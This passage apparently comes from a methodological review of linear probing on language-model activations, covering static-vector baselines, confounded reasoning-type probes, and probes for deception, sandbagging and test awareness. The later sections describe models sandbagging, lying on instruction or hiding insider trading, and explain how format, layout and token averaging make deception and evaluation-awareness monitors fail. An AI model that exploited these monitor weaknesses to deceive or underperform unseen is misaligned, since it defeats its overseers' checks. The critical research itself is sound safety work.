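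Holding out whole continents is a harder test, and probes on every representation did worse than a constant guess. This is weaker evidence against a map than it looks, because holding out the Americas, for example, forces a linear probe to predict longitudes farther west than nearly all those in its training data. For historical figures, with one period held out at a time, Pythia and Llama-2 reached an R² of 0.11 and 0.19, while the static vectors stayed below zero.

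Part of the models' advantage comes from identifying which person or place a name refers to, which an average of word vectors cannot do. Barenholtz supplied this information with Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. On the places and people it covers, these vectors gave an R² of 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, against about 0.90 and 0.82 for Llama-2-7B. They matched Pythia's R² on coordinates, but their median error was 2,448 km, against 1,192 km for Pythia. The comparison also favours the static vectors because each is already linked to the right person or place, which a language model has to infer, and because they come from the same encyclopedia as the place names.

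### Subtracting the static vectors from the activations

Barenholtz also residualised the activations on the static vectors and probed what was left. This removed at most a third of the activations' variance but most of the probe's performance. For Llama-2-7B, the R² fell from 0.88 to 0.27–0.39 for coordinates and from 0.78 to 0.29–0.33 for year of death.

Barenholtz checked this result with two nulls. The variance-matched null removed random directions that accounted for the same share of variance, to test whether any removal of that size would do similar damage. The shuffled null assigned the static vectors to the wrong places or people, to test for an artefact of the regression. Performance barely changed in either case.

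Neither null deals with the cost of residualisation when the confound correlates with the target. Suppose one feature of the activation encodes latitude plus noise unrelated to words, and predicts latitude with an R² of q. If static vectors explain a share s of the variance in latitude, subtracting what they predict leaves an R² of

(1 − s)²/(1/q − s).

With q = 0.88 and the static vectors' scores as s, this gives 0.30–0.42 for coordinates, close to the 0.27–0.39 that Barenholtz measured. The same calculation for year of death gives 0.26–0.39. A network whose encoding of geography did not depend on word associations would therefore show about the same drop. Random directions and mismatched vectors can't be used to detect this, because they are unrelated to latitude and remove little information about it.

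Barenholtz draws a more limited conclusion, that the overlap consists mostly of country and century membership. Adding the static vectors to the activations raised the R² by at most 0.01, so a probe could already get almost all of the static vectors' information about the target from the activations. Conditional probing measures how much the activations add to the static vectors. For coordinates, the R² is 0.50–0.59 with static word vectors alone and 0.88 with both, so Llama-2's activations add roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

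### The pain direction and its changing comparison sets

The pain claim in *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) is a good test of how much a probing conclusion depends on the baseline. The paper uses 200 sentences written for the study, half describing pain and half describing fear, negative emotion, bad events, harmless bodily sensations or neutral facts. Its pain direction is the difference in means between the pain sentences and all the controls, with some of the controls' main directions of variation removed. An independent review found that keyword classifiers reached an AUROC of at most 0.73 on the natural sentences and concluded that the separation was not lexical. But static vectors then reached 0.85–0.88, about halfway between the scores of the keyword classifiers and those of the language models.

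The study originally argued that pain was distinct from fear because the two directions had a low cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Its second version added further control sets and recomputed the similarities against common baselines. The separation scores did not change, but the similarities did:

| | Pain measured against all controls | Everything measured against neutral sentences |
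|---|---|---|
| Pain and fear | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Pain and negative emotion | 0.21 | 0.77 |

A simple calculation produces a similar change. Suppose the average sentence about pain, fear, negative emotion or bad events contains one unit of shared distress and one unit of something specific to its category. Sentences about bodily sensations contain only a component of their own, and neutral sentences contain neither. Pain and fear have a cosine of 0.5 when both are measured against neutral sentences. If fear is still measured that way but the average of all five controls is subtracted from pain, this removes 60% of pain's shared distress and also subtracts some of what is specific to fear, which lowers the cosine to 0.12.

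Tagliabue and colleagues now say that pain shares a substantial component with fear and negative emotion, and that a distinct component remains after the shared part is removed. In their abstract, they still describe the pain direction as nearly orthogonal to fear and negative valence, which is true only when they subtract the controls. Static GloVe vectors show the same pattern, with the cosine between pain and fear rising from 0.05 to 0.61 without that subtraction.

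Tagliabue and colleagues tested four sets of static vectors and found that they also separate pain from the controls (AUROC 0.84–0.88). The evidence favoring the language models over static vectors comes from other tests. Static vectors only weakly separate pain from intense positive experiences (AUROC 0.66–0.71), whereas the pain directions separate the two in all 25 models. The directions from natural and template sentences were also more similar in the language models, with a cosine of 0.61, compared with 0.14–0.30 in the static vectors.

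They also compared conversations in which a user mistreats the model with conversations in which the user suffers. In the language models, mistreatment scored 1.03 standard deviations higher on the pain direction. In the static vectors, the difference was between −0.44 and +0.30. Fixed word associations therefore can't explain the difference in the language models, although the form of address may explain part of it. Praise and kindness directed at the model scored −0.03, compared with 0.43 for mistreatment and −0.35 for neutral conversations, so they raised the score above neutral by about two-fifths as much as mistreatment did.

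Another control kept the insults but changed their target, for example from "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". Scores fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the type of insult, although such a change would barely alter averaged word vectors. The drop does not establish that the direction represents the model's own pain, because a user who insults himself may seem to be suffering, and the researchers had found that user suffering lowers the score.

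### Does a strong baseline refute a representation?

A text baseline depends on the prompts and labels, not on the network. In the numerical example, format alone predicts harmfulness with 80% accuracy for all three networks, including the one that encodes only harmfulness. The baseline therefore cannot show that a network lacks a representation of harmfulness. It does mean that a probe accuracy of 80% is not evidence of such a representation, because we would expect that accuracy with or without one.

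Barenholtz takes this position and does not claim that language models lack world models. A language model has to learn whatever it knows about geography from text, so even if it had built a real map from word associations, static vectors computed from similar text would still predict coordinates fairly well. One could go further than Barenholtz and prefer word associations as the simpler explanation until someone finds evidence against them, which is reasonable as a rule about the burden of proof. The original probe result still shows that the information is present, whatever its origin.

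Beating a baseline is also limited evidence. Llama-2's advantage over static vectors could come from a map or from richer associations than a single vector per word can hold. To tell which, Barenholtz recommends testing items where the words suggest one answer and the property being probed suggests another. Sofroniew and colleagues ran similar tests, changing one quantity in a scenario while keeping the wording nearly constant, and averaged word vectors cannot reproduce the results.

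### Prompts with misleading words

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) made the wording of requests conflict with what the probes had to predict. They probed four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for three properties of a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs computation, and whether it changes something in the world. A prediction counted as correct only if all three answers were right, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The text baselines were a bag-of-words classifier, one that also used short character sequences, and one that used sentence embeddings, all trained on the same 1,600 requests as the probes.

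| | Probes | Text baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, 920 requests | 92.5–94.8% | 83.3–86.0% |
| Misleading test, 220 requests | 58.2–62.3% | 35.9–38.6% |

One misleading request asks how many cables are listed in a report titled "Current Stock". The title suggests a need for live inventory data, but the request already gives the number. On such requests, the probes' lead over the best baseline grew from 7–9 points to 20–24. With 220 requests, each score has a standard error of about three points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the wider lead. Choo and colleagues finalized the set before they evaluated any classifier. Selecting requests that the text classifiers got wrong would have guaranteed low baseline scores.

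The probes use something that these baselines miss, but they scored 30 to 34 points lower on the misleading requests, so wording still influences them heavily. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was right about computation in 67% of the requests designed to mislead on that question, and right about changes to the world in 97%. The 97% is less impressive than it seems because the labelling rule relies on the explicit verbs in the request. "Find a hotel" counts as a request for information even if the user plans to book. The probe may therefore have succeeded by recognising verbs in context, which takes more than counting words but still relies mainly on wording. Choo and colleagues did not include static word vectors among the baselines or test whether the models use the probed information when they choose a tool.

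## A worked case: do probes detect types of reasoning?

Following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, researchers often divide reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are, induction generalises from particular cases, and abduction proposes an explanation for something observed. Sahoo and colleagues looked for these types in the activations of Qwen3-14B. Their probe separated the three types perfectly before they applied a control and not at all afterwards, so they concluded that the probe had detected only the format of the tasks. But the control would have produced the same drop even in a model that did represent the three types.

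### The three benchmarks

Sahoo and colleagues took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks and labeled each question by its benchmark. Logic problems from LogiQA 2.0 represented deduction, and school science questions from ARC-Challenge represented induction. Abduction was represented by αNLI, where the model chooses which of two events better explains how a short story got from its beginning to its end. The model answered 86% of the questions correctly. Sahoo and colleagues switched off its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, because that reasoning would add further format differences.

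At layer 32, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt identified the label with 100% accuracy. The three clusters of activations barely overlapped and had different intrinsic dimensions (20.6, 28.5 and 33.6), which estimate how many independent directions the points vary in. Sahoo and colleagues then used ridge regression to remove whatever could be predicted from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

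### Why accuracy had to fall

Suppose the average activation for benchmark k is

m_k = μ + f_k + t_k,

where μ is the overall average, f_k is the effect of the benchmark's format and t_k is the effect of the type of reasoning it requires. Each type comes from a single benchmark, so regressing out the source subtracts f_k + t_k as a whole, whether the differences come from format or from reasoning.

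Without the ridge penalty, the three class means would be equal, as they were at r = 1 in the numerical example, and a linear probe would have nothing to use. The penalty leaves a small part of the differences between the means. For example, with 200 training questions per benchmark and a penalty of 1, about 0.5% of each benchmark's deviation from the overall average would remain. The probe evidently could not use what remained.

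This regression removed practically all the linear information about the label. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that it may have removed genuine signal along with the format, but they understate the problem by calling it conservative. They also recommend comparing a probe's accuracy on the reasoning label with its accuracy on the source. In their data, the reasoning and source labels divide the examples identically, so the two accuracies must match.

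### Option count and response length

Sahoo and colleagues also restricted the data to four-option questions, which controls for option count but not for source. This kept LogiQA and ARC and removed αNLI, whose questions have two options. The probe remained nearly perfect, so it did not need option count to tell LogiQA from ARC. It could still have used other surface differences, such as the different vocabulary of logic problems and school science, or the context field, which the prompt template omitted for ARC questions whose context repeated the question.

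The study also reports that a classifier given only the option count scores 33.3%, which is hard to explain. Such a classifier should identify all 250 αNLI questions by their two options and get half of the other 500 right by guessing, for a total of 500 out of 750, or 66.7%. A classifier would score 33.3% if its input were the same for every question. An error in recording the option count could have caused this, but that is a guess.

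Sahoo and colleagues suggest the most useful missing analysis, which is to regress out option count and response length but not source. Accuracy would probably have stayed high, because removing option count moves the αNLI average to the midpoint between the LogiQA and ARC averages but doesn't change the difference between those two. A three-class linear probe can still separate three groups along a line if they are far enough apart. High accuracy would have shown that linear effects of option count and response length weren't the whole explanation, but subject matter and vocabulary could still have explained the accuracy.

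Removing response length is also questionable, because the model produces the response after the activation that the probe reads. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks as probes on prompt activations from eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the instruction-tuned models, the probes' predictions correlated strongly with response length and, on mathematics problems, with the number of reasoning steps. The correlations were weaker but still strong when they trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on another. *LARFT* (2026) reports a similar result for response length at the first generated token.

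There is also evidence that the activations help to set response length. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used a linear probe to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the question's activations, mostly in Qwen models, and found directions whose magnitude changed that number. Those models were reasoning at length and Qwen3-14B was not, so the mechanism may differ. But if deductive problems lead a model to plan longer answers, response length is partly a consequence of reasoning type, and regressing it out removes some of what the probe is meant to detect. Prompt length does not have this problem, because it is fixed before the model runs.

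Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the benchmark's label in 42.5% of cases, against 33.3% by chance, which they took as a sign that the model uses largely the same strategy for all three types. If the comparison covered all 750 questions, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so the match is weak but unlikely to be due to chance. The match may reflect vocabulary as much as reasoning. As they point out, hand-written descriptions can also miss subtle differences.

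| Analysis | Result | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | The activations identify the benchmark |
| Source, option count and response length regressed out | about 33.5% | Nothing about reasoning types, since any model would score about this |
| Four-option questions only | nearly 100% | The probe can tell LogiQA from ARC without option count |
| Option count as the only input | 33.3% reported, 66.7% expected | Nothing until the discrepancy is explained |
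| Written reasoning matched to descriptions | 42.5% | A weak link between the label and the text the model writes |
| Only option count and response length regressed out | not done | Would test whether these two variables explain the separation |

Their steering experiment found no sign that the directions between the clusters control the type of reasoning, but it used at most 15 questions.

Sahoo and colleagues are nevertheless right about their main target. Neither the original 100% nor the well-separated clusters were evidence that the model represents reasoning types, because any difference between the benchmarks could have produced both. They are also right that the flaw lies in the design and would recur with any model. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* trained a "reasoning" probe to distinguish HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, from TriviaQA questions, which require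 one. The paper argues that this isolates the extra computation because both datasets consist of general-knowledge questions. But each class again comes from a single dataset, so the probe could be detecting any other difference between the two. However, the results of Sahoo and colleagues do not support the stronger claim that the separation is entirely due to format.

### Several benchmarks for each label

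More questions from the same three benchmarks would not separate reasoning type from benchmark, because each type comes from only one benchmark. In their permutation test, Sahoo and colleagues shuffled the labels of individual questions, as if the 750 questions were independent examples of the three types. The appropriate test is to shuffle the labels of whole benchmarks, but every such shuffle produces the same three groups under different names, so p is always 1. Holding out a whole benchmark fails too, because the probe would have no training examples of that type.

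Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) applied both of these tests to a related question, without replicating the experiment itself, in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* They chose 16 subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, and classed eight as knowledge (such as anatomy and law) and eight as reasoning (such as formal logic and college physics). All the questions had four options and the same prompt layout. They tested each probe on subjects absent from its training data, then repeated the whole analysis, including the choice of layer, for every way of dividing the 16 subjects into two groups of eight. There are 6,435 such divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00016.

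In all five models (7 to 31 billion parameters), the probes recognised the real division in new subjects. Their macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the two classes) was 0.78–0.81, with p-values of 0.0016–0.0042. But a classifier trained on the prompt text did almost as well. Under matched conditions, the activations added only 0.017–0.070, which was not significant in any model. The layer that separated the groups best also varied between sets of subjects.

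A further test shows that treating questions as independent is misleading. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad divided the subjects into two arbitrary groups and trained an ordinary probe, with questions from the same subjects in both the training and test sets. The difference between the groups was significant, but it was no longer significant when they held out whole subjects.

They also regressed out what the prompt's wording predicted. The knowledge–reasoning difference was no longer significant, but the remaining activations still identified individual subjects, so the regression had not erased everything. Regressing out the subject itself would have repeated the problem with Sahoo and colleagues' control, because each subject belongs to only one class. The result doesn't rule out a shared representation of reasoning. The researchers say their test could have missed a moderate effect,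 and the regression may have removed genuine signal that correlates with wording.

With two benchmarks for each of the three types studied by Sahoo and colleagues, there would be 15 distinct ways to group the benchmarks, so the smallest possible p-value would be 0.067. With three per type, there would be 280 groupings and the smallest p-value would be 0.0036. Subject matter could still vary with the label, as mathematics does in the MMLU comparison, so such a study would also need a text baseline.

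### Different types of reasoning in the same format

A stronger design includes every type of reasoning within each format. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied this approach to a different confound. When a benchmark combines easy questions about events before a model's training cutoff with questions about later events, the model answers the first group correctly and the second incorrectly, so a probe for correctness can succeed by detecting dates. The study added obscure questions from before the cutoff, which the model often got wrong, and then tested the probe on pre-cutoff questions alone. The equivalent here would be to write abductive and inductive questions in LogiQA's format. Sahoo and colleagues suggest using benchmarks that share a format, and also probing for subtypes of reasoning within LogiQA.

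*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared types of reasoning within the same datasets. The researchers had three models solve mathematics and theorem problems, and used GPT-5 to label passages of the solutions as one of eight operations, including deduction, recall and arithmetic. Probes on Qwen3-8B's activations reached an average AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.849 for the best word-count classifier and 0.718 for a classifier that used only a passage's position. On passages containing words typical of a competing operation, the probes' AUROC was still 0.919.

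The source benchmark cannot explain this result, but the labels limit what it shows. GPT-5 assigned them by reading the passages, so the text determines the labels, and a better text classifier might match the activations. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on only 64 of 84 passages. The result shows that the activations are better than word counts at distinguishing operations the model is putting into words. It does not address induction or abduction, or whether the model prepares for a type of reasoning before it starts writing.

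Matched materials for deduction and abduction already exist. Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, wrote 216 problems of each type from 27 sets of terms, such as "balls", "white" and "in the bag". They did not probe activations, and their prompts asked for a hypothesis in one task and a conclusion in the other, so a probe could have read the instruction. With one neutral instruction for all problems, their terms would allow the following design:

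| Rule | "These balls were in the bag." | "These balls are white." |
|---|---|---|
| "All things that were in the bag are white." | Deduction: they are white | Abduction: they were in the bag |
| "All white things were in the bag." | Abduction: they are white | Deduction: they were in the bag |

Each sentence occurs once with each type, so only the combination of the two sentences determines the type, and a classifier that only counts words scores 50%. An untrained network would be another useful baseline, as it was for He and colleagues' prompts with two names. Testing the probe on other forms of argument would show whether it had learned more than this pattern. For induction, *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) offers a way to generate inductive and abductive questions in a common format.

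A problem's label describes the reasoning it calls for, but the model may use a different kind. Abe and colleagues' abduction task includes 108 problems where the correct answer is that neither option is a good explanation. GPT-4, given no worked examples, got none of them right. In these problems, one option follows deductively from the premises, so GPT-4 may have been deducing when the task called for abduction. A probing study should therefore check the model's answers as well as the labels.

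A probe in this design that generalised to new forms of argument and beat both baselines would be evidence that the model distinguishes deduction from abduction. If the probe stayed at chance despite enough data to detect a moderate effect, that would be evidence against a linear distinction at the layer and token tested, though the distinction could still appear once the model has begun to write its answer.

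## Probes for deception, test awareness and truth

A deceptive answer can look like an honest one, so safety researchers train probes to detect deception from a model's activations. They also probe for test awareness, meaning a difference in activations between tests and real use, because a model with this difference could behave well only in tests. Other probes target whether the model represents a statement as true. In all three cases, the label tends to coincide with another feature of the prompt, such as an instruction to lie or the layout of a benchmark question.

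### Removing the text that reveals the behaviour

Researchers often produce bad behaviour by telling the model to behave badly. For example, a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) may tell the model to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, and a model that reasons before answering may write that it is sandbagging. Anyone who can read the prompt or the reasoning can then detect the sandbagging without a probe.

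In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, Boxo, Neelappa and Raval tested probes in three settings: sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. When they filtered out the tokens that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts and written reasoning, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

The drop in probe scores after filtering could mean that the probes had mostly been detecting text that a person could read. But filtering may also have removed context the model needed. If a researcher deletes the system prompt before running the model, the model no longer has an instruction to sandbag, so there may be no sandbagging to detect. If the researcher instead runs the model on the whole prompt and withholds only the activations at the revealing tokens from the probe, the model keeps its context. But later activations can still carry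 information about the instruction, so even a high score after filtering could come from the instruction.

To get around this, Boxo and colleagues trained models to show the behaviour without stating it. On these models, the AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluations. The researchers removed no context here, so the lower scores favour the explanation that the probes depended on readable text. However, the comparison changes the model as well as the text. A model trained to give wrong answers may do so by habit, without representing that it is holding anything back, and a probe for deliberate underperformance would then correctly find nothing. Either way, a high score on prompted sandbagging is poor evidence that the probe would catch a model that sandbags without saying so.

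### Test awareness and the layout of benchmarks

Probes for test awareness are usually trained to distinguish benchmark questions from requests that real users sent to a chatbot. Unlike most user requests, benchmark questions have a rigid layout, often with lettered options. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from evaluation context for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She had another language model rewrite user requests as benchmark questions, and she took casual text from the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a dialogue reasoning benchmark. The table gives the share of each group that the probes at layer 24 classified as evaluation.

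| Prompts | Probe trained on the first two groups | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Dialogue openings from a benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The usual probe followed the layout almost perfectly. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and user requests. A formal tone can't explain it either, because the probe still classified nearly all the requests as real use after they were rewritten in academic language with the same layout.

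The usual probe may not have been wrong about the rewritten requests. A user's question with four lettered options looks like an exam question, and a model given only the prompt could reasonably treat it as one. Layout is then partly a cue that the model is being tested, and it could activate a real representation of being tested. Devbunova claims only that the usual probes fail to isolate test awareness, not that models lack it.

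The success of the probe trained on all four groups is also weak evidence. The opening lines of the dialogues contain no question and nothing that marks them as a test, so a probe that classifies them all as evaluation has probably learned to recognise MuTual. Each group has its own source or rewriting process, and a linear probe with thousands of inputs can usually separate any two of four groups from the other two if their means are distinct. One could check this by training a probe on a meaningless pairing, with benchmark questions and user requests in one class and the remaining two groups in the other. If the groups differed only in layout and context, and the effects of these were additive, the two classes would have the same mean activation and a linear probe could not separate them. Success on this pairing would therefore show that the probe can separate the groups by their sources.

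*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) avoids the layout problem in training by using 16 matched pairs, which contrast, for example, talking to a real user with talking to an AI evaluator. The study then tested the resulting direction on 100 user requests and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. The AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer in all six models.

These test prompts still differ in topic, style and length, as the study acknowledges. The direction could separate them by overlapping somewhat with just one of the many differences between MASK and ordinary chat, even if, as the study argues, surface features are unlikely to dominate a direction built from matched pairs. Random directions had an average AUROC of about 0.5, as they would on any data, because the AUROCs of a direction and its opposite add up to 1. Their spread is more informative, and the study reports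 that it was narrow. Still, random directions are easy to beat because they have no connection to the meaning of the text. A stricter control would be a direction built from 16 pairs with some unrelated difference in framing, such as talking to a doctor or a lawyer.

Some results also fit poorly with a general representation of being tested. The AUROC fell below chance at several layers, especially in the Olmo models. In Nemotron3-49B, averaging the score over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle layers. When the researchers chose the cut-off using two other benchmarks, which covered mathematics and trivia, accuracy on MASK was below chance. The averaged score separated the prompts, but whether high or low scores indicated "evaluation" depended on the benchmark.

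The study also used a language model to rate how clearly each output showed awareness of being tested. Across models and layers, the correlation between these ratings and the probe's scores stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models random directions correlated better. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs were rated zero, which left little variation for any direction to predict. Steering with the probe's direction raised the ratings in several models. A natural next test would be to score Devbunova's rewritten requests with this direction, since neither study has both matched layouts in training and testing and included a convincing example of each combination.

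### Lies told on instruction

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained one probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and another on answers to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct when it concealed insider trading or sandbagged on safety evaluations, and report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With a cut-off that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers, but they consider this insufficient as a robust defence.

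These tests are harder than testing on a held-out fifth of the training data because the scenarios are new, but they don't show what the probe detects. Kumar (2026) examined this question in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, using four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The training data were 1,000 factual questions, each asked once with a system prompt requesting an honest answer and once with a system prompt requesting a false answer. Probes at the last token of the answer had an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every model.

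One of Kumar's controls regressed out the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, in case lying simply makes the model less certain. This changed the AUROC by at most 0.004 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A linear effect of entropy therefore cannot explain the scores, and a study with only this control would have reported success.

Another check used the fact that the models often failed to lie. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have given the correct answer despite its instructions. Kumar scored the successful and failed lies separately:

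| Model | Successful lies | Correct answers despite the instruction to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The probe gives identical scores to a lie and to a correct answer produced under an instruction to lie. Kumar concludes that it detects the model's state under a deceptive prompt. That state could be an intention to deceive or just a record of the instruction, and Kumar thinks the second is more likely because the scores are identical.

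Kumar's text baseline, a TF-IDF classifier, did not reveal this problem, almost certainly because it did not see the system prompts. If it had, it could easily have told the two kinds of instruction apart, but its AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.56. That low score makes the probe look far better than reading the text. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, proposes judging deception probes by their advantage over a monitor without access to activations. Here, that advantage depends on which text the monitor receives.

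Kumar also had the models answer in eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. For the 27B model, the average AUROC fell from nearly 1 to 0.485. A probe trained on plain answers and four of the styles reached 0.983 on the other four, and Kumar attributes the earlier drop to narrow training data. However, the second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and at layer 34 the probe trained without extra styles already scored 0.921 on the same four. The extra styles therefore added only about 0.06 at that layer, and the change of layer may account for most of the recovery. Something else may also have changed between the experiments, because the 4B model's average without extra styles rose from 0.759 to about 0.91. Both layers score almost 1 on plain answers, so a researcher comparing them on those answers alone could not have foreseen the difference.

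Transfer to other kinds of deception was worse. In the 27B model, the probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.460 on role-played deception and 0.147 on answers that contradicted what the model appeared to believe. The second score is far below chance (0.5), so the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the deceptive ones. A confound can cause this if it accompanies lying in one dataset and honesty in the other. Kumar attributes the result to the model encoding the two kinds of deception along different directions, but the transfer scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

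### Which tokens the probe averages

An unreviewed forum study from September 2026 found a similar reversal in five smaller Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It reused Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' transcripts, so the small models were processing lies told by a 70-billion-parameter model. Probes had an average AUROC of 0.88–0.91 when tested on the dataset they were trained on, but 0.468 when tested on other datasets. Probes trained on role-play consistently scored deceptive sandbagging answers as less deceptive than honest ones, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273.

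The role-play data were free dialogue, while the sandbagging answers were multiple-choice with reasoning and tags. The author suspected that averaging the activations over the whole answer had made the probe sensitive to layout. In a follow-up, also unreviewed, on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the author replaced each sandbagging answer with a fixed sentence stating the chosen option, and trained separate probes on the whole answer and on its last four tokens.

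| Tokens averaged | Original answers | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The same change to the text raised the score by 0.207 when the probe used averages over whole answers and lowered it by 0.192 when the probe used the last four tokens. A researcher who saw only the first result would conclude that the original wording had caused much of the reversal, while one who saw only the second would conclude that the wording had helped the probe.

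Averaging a probe's scores over a whole response can rank a deceptive response below an honest one. Suppose an honest response scores 0 at every token. A deceptive response has 100 reasoning tokens that score −0.2 each because of their layout, followed by four answer tokens that score 2 each because of the deception. The deceptive response averages (−20 + 8)/104 ≈ −0.12 over all its tokens, which is below the honest response, but 2 over the last four. Using only the last tokens does not remove the influence of the earlier text, though, because the model's activations at the end also depend on everything before them.

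The follow-up does not establish that layout caused the reversal. The fixed sentence removed both the layout and the reasoning, which held much of what might have expressed deception. Removing only the tags had not helped in earlier trials. The source of the questions is also a confound. Most of the deceptive answers were to questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and most of the honest ones were to questions from MMLU, so the source alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946. Only 21 deceptive answers were to MMLU questions and only 29 honest ones were to WMDP questions, so matching on source would leave 100 of the 912 examples. That would still be enough to distinguish an AUROC of 0.22 from chance.

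The forum study's results do not contradict those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who studied a much larger model as it generated its own lies. They also excluded the earlier reasoning when scoring answers, whereas the forum study's main analysis included it.

### Truth under negation, instructions and role-play

Negation provides a simple control for truth probes. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10.

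A probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together would produce this pattern. Let m be +1 if the city is in the country and −1 if not, and let s be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The truth of the statement is then

y = m · s.

A probe for m predicts y with an AUROC of 1 on affirmative statements, where m and y are identical, and 0 on negated statements, where they are opposites. In an even mixture, m and y are uncorrelated and the AUROC is 0.5, so including both kinds of statement is a form of matching.

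In the middle layers, the probe trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variance related to truth lay along a direction that reverses under negation and how much lay along one that does not. At layer 7, the shares were about 38% for the direction that reverses and 10% for the other. At layer 12, they were about 33% each, and in the middle layers the direction unaffected by negation became the stronger one. Bürger and colleagues had earlier concluded from layer 12 alone that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, but Poulis and colleagues argue that this layer is a transitional stage.

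The choice of layer may also explain some disagreement about negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe, and counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success. It examined selected layers, while Poulis and colleagues found failure and success at different layers of the same model. The threshold is also low. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a country. It scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, which would count as success, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82.

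Asking the model to judge the statement changed the results again. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, and for simple facts the new truth direction was almost perpendicular to the old one. The new prompt also moved the probed token from a full stop to a colon, but results were consistent when the prompt ended with a full stop. Probes trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly to factual statements without the question, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. A researcher could therefore conclude that arithmetic truth and factual truth are related or largely separate, depending on the prompt.

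Role-play can reverse a truth direction within a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed prewritten conversations to a Gemma model, including one in which the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The factuality direction still worked on generic questions, but it reversed on questions related to the conversation, so that factual answers scored as non-factual. A researcher who tested only generic questions would have found the direction stable. The reversal could mean that the direction represents what is true within the role, or what the model is likely to say next. Either would agree with factual truth in an ordinary conversation.

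### What failed transfer can show

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes generally failed on new tasks and that most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. It concludes that models represent truth differently in each task. But a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so some of these directions may overlap considerably.

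Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a probe's failure to transfer between datasets does not rule out a shared direction. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one of definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics worked on the other four. These probes were close to chance, with AUROCs of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies and on a dataset in which the model is prompted to pretend to be dishonest. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

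The low score on the pretence dataset depends on its unusual labels. Ying and colleagues count true statements as lies there because the user expects false ones. With these labels, a probe that still detected factual truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that detected what the user expects would have an AUROC near 1, so the score of 0.55 fits neither. A probe trained on the pretence dataset scored about 0.28 on the ordinary datasets, so it had partly learned the reverse of factual truth.

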